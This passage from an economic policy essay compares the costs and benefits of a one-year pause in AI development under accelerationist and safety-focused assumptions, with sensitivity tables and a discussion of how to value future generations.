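In a $30 trillion economy, losing 18 points of growth for a year lowers output by $5.4 trillion. With accelerationist inputs, a 38-month pause costs $5.4 trillion × 25 × 38/12, or $427.5 trillion, and the lost lead adds $37.5 trillion. With safety-focused inputs, output recovers evenly over five years, so the loss is $5.4 trillion × 2.5, or $13.5 trillion. A year without the lead adds $1.5 trillion.

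| Result | Accelerationist | Safety-focused |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the pause (*C*) | $465 trillion | $15 trillion |
| Probability needed to justify it | 29 percent | 0.9 percent |
| Probability assumed | 5 percent | 75 percent |
| Expected gain from pausing | −$386 trillion | +$1,175 trillion |

Each camp's conclusion follows from its inputs. The accelerationist would support a pause only if the danger were about six times as likely as he believes, while the safety-focused analyst would still support one if she had overestimated the danger by a factor of 75.

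The dollar amounts are not realistic. The lives are valued at $3,400 trillion, which is more than a century of American output and more than anyone could pay. In Jones's own model, the best level of spending to reduce AI risk averages a little over 8 percent of GDP, about $2.4 trillion a year. The estimate of lost output is also crude, since it ignores discounting and values a dollar equally however rich people become. The 75 percent is the probability of losing control of AI, which might not kill everyone.

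If the true value of the lives saved were a tenth as large, the safety-focused threshold would rise to about 9 percent, still well below 75 percent. Under the accelerationist's assumptions, no probability would then justify a pause.

### Which input matters most

The table shows how the probability needed to justify the pause changes if one camp adopts a single input from the other. Both camps use the same growth estimate, so the growth row instead uses the half point implied by the median in the survey of economists and AI experts.

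| Input changed | Threshold, starting from accelerationist inputs | Threshold, starting from safety-focused inputs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29 percent | 0.9 percent |
| Recovery of lost output | 5 percent | 8.6 percent |
| Length of the pause | 11 percent | 2.8 percent |
| Time without the lead | 27 percent | 3.2 percent |
| Growth AI would add | 3.1 percent | 0.1 percent |

Recovery changes the threshold more than any other input the camps dispute. If accelerationists accepted that output would catch up within five years, their threshold would fall to almost exactly the 5 percent probability they assume, even with a 38-month pause. The lead hardly affects their answer because they already expect to lose so much output, though someone who thought that losing the lead meant military defeat would count it as a far greater loss.

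The probability of danger changes the expected gain more than anything else in the table, though it doesn't change the threshold. Accelerationists would support the pause despite its $465 trillion cost if they accepted the 75 percent estimate. Safety-focused analysts would still support it even at 5 percent, because they expect it to cost so little. A better forecast of catastrophe might therefore change accelerationists' minds about the pause but not safety-focused analysts'.

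The accelerationist case depends as much on growth as on recovery. If AI added only half a percentage point to growth, accelerationists should favour a pause even at a 5 percent risk, provided the pause removed 47 percent of that risk. An accelerationist who expects AI to be economically ordinary therefore has a weaker argument against a pause than Barnett, who expects it to transform everything.

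### What a year would achieve

The assumption that a one-year pause removes 47 percent of the danger matters more than any of the five inputs. If a pause removed only 1 percent, it would save $34 trillion when the warning is true. That is less than the accelerationist thinks a pause costs, so on that estimate no probability of a true warning could justify one. The safety-focused analyst's threshold for pausing would rise from 0.9 percent to 44 percent.

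In one online debate, an opponent and a supporter of pausing AI disagreed about how much a pause would reduce existential risk, and neither had a measurement to cite. The opponent said he would reject a five-year delay that cut the risk by 0.001 percentage points but would seriously consider one that cut it by 10 points. He expected the effect to be tiny. The supporter replied that a well-timed pause of five years or less could roughly halve the risk.

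Safety-focused analysts also disagree about how much an extra year or two would help. Amodei expects much more from it than Lifland does. If Lifland is right, a single year may help mainly by giving governments time to reach an agreement. A one-year pause on its own would then be harder to justify than the long slowdown he proposes.

### Values and future generations

Better forecasts would not settle every disagreement. In the same debate, participants estimated how large a cut in existential risk would make up for a year's delay. The opponent of pausing thought common sense implied nearly 1 percentage point. The supporter suggested about 0.1 points after including other dangers to society during the delay. On his own values, he required only 0.002 points if the delay's only effect was more deaths. Someone else guessed that society would choose about 0.01 points. The highest figure is about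 500 times the lowest, partly because the estimates count different effects of delay.

The opponent argued that people mostly care about those now alive, pointing out that societies spend far more on health care than on preventing extinction, save little, run up public debt and have fewer children. The supporter replied that societies also spend little on research explicitly meant to stop ageing, so the same reasoning suggests that people don't care much about living far longer either.

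Caring about future generations usually makes people more willing to pause. Jones finds that even modest concern for them substantially raises the optimal spending on safety in his model. In the calculation above, giving future generations enough weight to make preventing extinction ten times as valuable would lower the accelerationist threshold from 29 to 2.9 percent. Accelerationists would then support the pause at their own 5 percent probability.

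In *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, Barnett predicts that most valuable lives in the future will belong to digital minds, and argues that the end of humanity would not be the end of everything that matters. He hopes that people and AI will coexist peacefully, and says it would be a terrible tragedy if AI turned violent. But if AI successors would be conscious and have good lives, concern for the distant future gives less reason to delay creating them. We can't learn from a forecast of economic growth whether they would meet those conditions.

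### Costs and benefits that each side leaves out

Accelerationists often estimate the benefits of speed without considering the benefits of delay. Barnett's electricity comparison describes the growth that a pause would stop, but electricity in 1880 posed no comparable risk of extinction that a pause could have reduced. Krier similarly omits the benefits of delay when he uses Clancy's trillion-dollar estimate to criticise pausing.

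The entrepreneur John Collison raised a similar argument in *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2025), asking whether, if AI could bring 10 percent annual growth, the biggest risk might be slowing it down by mistake. Growth of 10 percent instead of 2 percent would add $2.4 trillion to American output in the first year. On Jones's valuation, a delay that lost this amount once would be worthwhile if it lowered everyone's risk of death by 0.07 percentage points. If the same loss recurred every year for 25 years, the delay would have to lower the risk by about 1.8 points.

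Some safety-focused estimates treat delay as almost harmless. *How would you estimate the value of delaying AGI by 1 day*, a forum post that its author describes as less polished than usual, assumes more than a 10 percent chance that artificial general intelligence would kill everyone. At 10 percent, with a population of ten billion, a day's delay adds an expected one billion days of life in total. Estimates from the charity evaluator GiveWell imply that donors can save a day of life for about 50 cents, so the post values the delay at $500 million. It calls any harm to people's lives from the delay negligible compared with the risk of dying.

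But advanced AI might have saved many of the 170,000 people who die every day from other causes. Suppose it had a 90 percent chance of going well and would then have given each of those people another 18 years. A day's delay would lose about a billion days of life, which cancels the whole benefit of the delay. If AI would have added only two years, most of the benefit would remain. A delay that gave researchers time to make AI safer would be worth more than in either calculation, because it could prevent deaths from AI instead of postponing them by a day.
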